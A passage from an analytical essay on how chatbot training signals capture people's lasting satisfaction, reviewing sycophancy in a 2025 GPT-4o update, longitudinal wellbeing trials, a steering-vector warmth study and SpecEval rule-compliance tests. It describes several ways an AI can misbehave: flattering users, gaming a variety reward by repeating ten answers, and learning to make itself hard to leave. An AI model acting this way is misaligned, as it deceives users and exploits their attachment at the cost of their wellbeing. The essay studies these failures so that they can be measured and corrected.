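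Other researchers change the training instead. According to *PRISM* (2026), recent methods reward rare outcomes or add a separate reward for answers that differ in wording or meaning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond in several distinct modes, and tests both the quality and the variety of its answers. These methods again put variety into the objective by hand, so their designers have to decide what counts as a real difference. They also usually compare answers to a single prompt, so a model could earn the full reward for variety by giving ten different answers to each question and repeating the same ten the next day.

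### Raters who disagree

The father's neighbour may have a child who insists on the lighthouse keeper story every night. A single score for each answer can't represent both households' preferences. If 80 percent of raters like calm stories and 20 percent like frightening ones, a model that maximises the average score gives everyone calm stories.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each item, 31,250 in all, to see where people disagreed. They then compared people's average ratings with scores from reward models, from language models used as judges, and from a measure of the probability language models assigned to each answer. The scores tracked people's ratings noticeably less well when people disagreed, or when they thought the answers were about equally good.

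Part of this drop is probably statistical. When answers are nearly equal in quality, there is little difference to predict, and when 25 people disagree, their average is less certain. Any imperfect judge would do worse on such items. But even a reward model that predicted the average perfectly would discard information about how strongly preferences differ between people or families, including how much repetition each person likes.

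### Approval in the moment

Ratings of single answers are also a poor guide to what makes people feel good for longer than a moment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, point out that the flattery broke OpenAI's own published rules, and that the company blamed the way it had weighted its feedback signals, which included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

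If a woman tells a chatbot about her plan to open a shop and it calls the plan brilliant, she may well click thumbs-up. The click records how she felt when she read the answer, and nobody asks her to rate it again two years later, when she has spent her savings on the shop.

The episode is evidence that writing a value down does not ensure that training instils it. OpenAI had a rule against this behaviour, but a change in how it trained the model overrode the rule. The outcome is mildly reassuring, because people noticed the problem and the company quickly reversed the change. But they noticed because the flattery was so crude. If a chatbot gradually narrowed what a person read and watched, each suggestion might seem fine to her, and she might never complain.

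### A month with a chatbot

Researchers can learn more by following the same people over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. OpenAI and MIT researchers ran the trial together and randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

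At first, the voice versions seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, though they tended to reduce dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

That last finding doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the results, although it helped publish a correlation that reflects badly on its product. The larger gap for the question of felt satisfaction is that the main outcomes measure harms, so someone who was neither lonely nor dependent could still have found the month dull.

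In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford directly measured how boring people found a chatbot. About 2,000 British adults talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated it from "boring" (0) to "engaging" (100), and also rated how likeable and helpful it was.

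The chatbot came in five versions of the same Llama model. The researchers had found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user as a friend would. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they made the chatbot warmer or more formal without changing its instructions. Each person got one version for the whole month. This table compares people who had a warm version with people who had a formal one:

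| Measure (0 to 100) | Difference for the warm versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, whole month | no clear difference |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |

Engagement ratings for the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per conversation, while those for the formal versions rose by 0.19. If those trends had continued, the two would have been equally engaging about twelve conversations after the study ended. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have concluded that warmth made the chatbot much more engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings like those developers use in training systematically overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

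This is the most direct evidence so far that single ratings miss something people learn by repetition. The effect was small, though. Ratings of the warm versions fell only about three points out of 100 over the month, and participants could choose from 25 topics, which probably kept the conversations fresh. The drop is unlikely to mean that people were just getting tired of the study, since ratings of the formal versions should then have fallen too.

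People stayed attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood. In all groups, they became sadder each week about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. For 23 percent of participants, it rose over the month while their ratings of the chatbot fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a formal one. They estimate one more for every 11 when comparing people who discuss their emotions with a warm version to people who discuss politics with a formal one.

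They interpret this as wanting diverging from liking, as in addiction research. They may be right, but sadness at parting is an imprecise measure of wanting, since people can be sad to leave colleagues they wouldn't choose to call. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The study also paid people to come back every day, so it couldn't show whether they would have kept returning on their own.

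After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or loneliness. They lifted people's mood more right after each conversation, but this benefit shrank. A hedonist who added up those moments would count a small gain for the warm versions, unless what people did with the rest of their day cancelled it out. The mood ratings can't settle that, because they cover only the times just before and after a conversation.

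### Whether models follow their written rules

Companies also try to specify wellbeing and autonomy in documents. *SpecEval*, by researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech, tests whether models follow these documents. A language model takes one rule at a time and writes prompts that might lead another model to break it. One rule in OpenAI's Model Spec is that models should show rational optimism, so one prompt is written as if from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet encouraged the student without overdoing it.

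In the main test, Ahmed and colleagues use each company's model as both the candidate and the judge, reasoning that it should at least satisfy the company's rules by its own standards. With 20 prompts per rule, Anthropic's models complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Scores were similar when they averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies.

The researchers chose prompts across a range of difficulty to get plenty of failures to study, so these figures don't show how often models break rules in ordinary use. The comparison between companies is also rough, because each company had different rules. Google's came from a 2022 paper about an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic's came from its 2023 constitution, which is much shorter than the one it published in January 2026.

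Some of the failures were the judges' mistakes. OpenAI's rule about imminent harm requires the assistant to try to prevent the harm, but also to give only generic advice and to say that it lacks training. Several models explained how to perform CPR, the emergency treatment for someone whose heart has stopped. The judges marked this as a violation because the instructions were too specific, although they were the most useful response the models could have given. Developers increasingly use such judgments as rewards in training. A model trained on these judgments would learn to give generic advice and a disclaimer to someone who needs CPR instructions.

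The same thing could happen with a rule about autonomy. Suppose the rule says to leave decisions to the user, and the woman with the shop asks which of two leases to sign. A judge that applied the rule literally might penalise a model for telling her that one lease lets the landlord evict her after a month. Without that warning, she would be freer in the sense that nobody had influenced her, but less able to choose well.

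Ahmed and colleagues leave conversations of several turns for future work, so their test, like single ratings, misses effects that build up over repeated use. A benchmark of wellbeing made of separate questions would miss them too. A chatbot could answer a lonely man's question about friendship perfectly and still be the reason he stays home evening after evening. To catch this, researchers would have to test models on long records of one person's use and score whether the latest answer was good for someone with that history. They could start with invented histories, which cost little, and then check the results against real histories that people had agreed to share.

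### Longer judgments and stronger systems

A superintelligence trained only on ratings of single answers would learn no more than a simple program about how people get bored with repetition. It could learn about boredom from people's writing, but training on the ratings would still reward it for ignoring what it had learned.

Collecting judgments of longer periods could help, but each one takes much more time. Each person in Kirk and colleagues' trial spent roughly 150 minutes over a month talking to one chatbot. In 150 minutes, a rater who compares two answers every two minutes would produce 75 judgments, while a participant would produce only one judgment of the whole month. A judgment of ten years would come far too late to be useful. Companies retired two of the fifteen models that Schaeffer and colleagues were studying before the researchers had finished their checks.

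Developers might instead train a model to predict long-term judgments from short-term ones. The month-long trial could provide a first test. Researchers would give a language model someone's first five conversations and ratings, then ask it to predict how engaging that person would find the twentieth. If its predictions were more accurate than assuming that ratings stay the same, and it predicted that people would find the warm chatbot less engaging over time, it would have learned something about how judgments change that ratings from a single session can't show. The trial could not test its predictions about judgments ten years later.

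People in the trial liked moderately warm versions best and were put off by the warmest, so trying too hard to be friendly was partly self-defeating. A more capable AI might be less likely to overshoot, because it could work out how much warmth suits each person and change the amount as they got used to it.

What an AI learned would depend largely on which long-term measure its developers chose. By the twentieth conversation, the warm chatbot was rated only slightly higher for engagement and the trend was against it, so an AI trained on engagement ratings would have less and less reason to act like a friend. Ratings for sadness at parting were higher for the warm chatbot and rising, so an AI trained on those would learn to make itself hard to leave.
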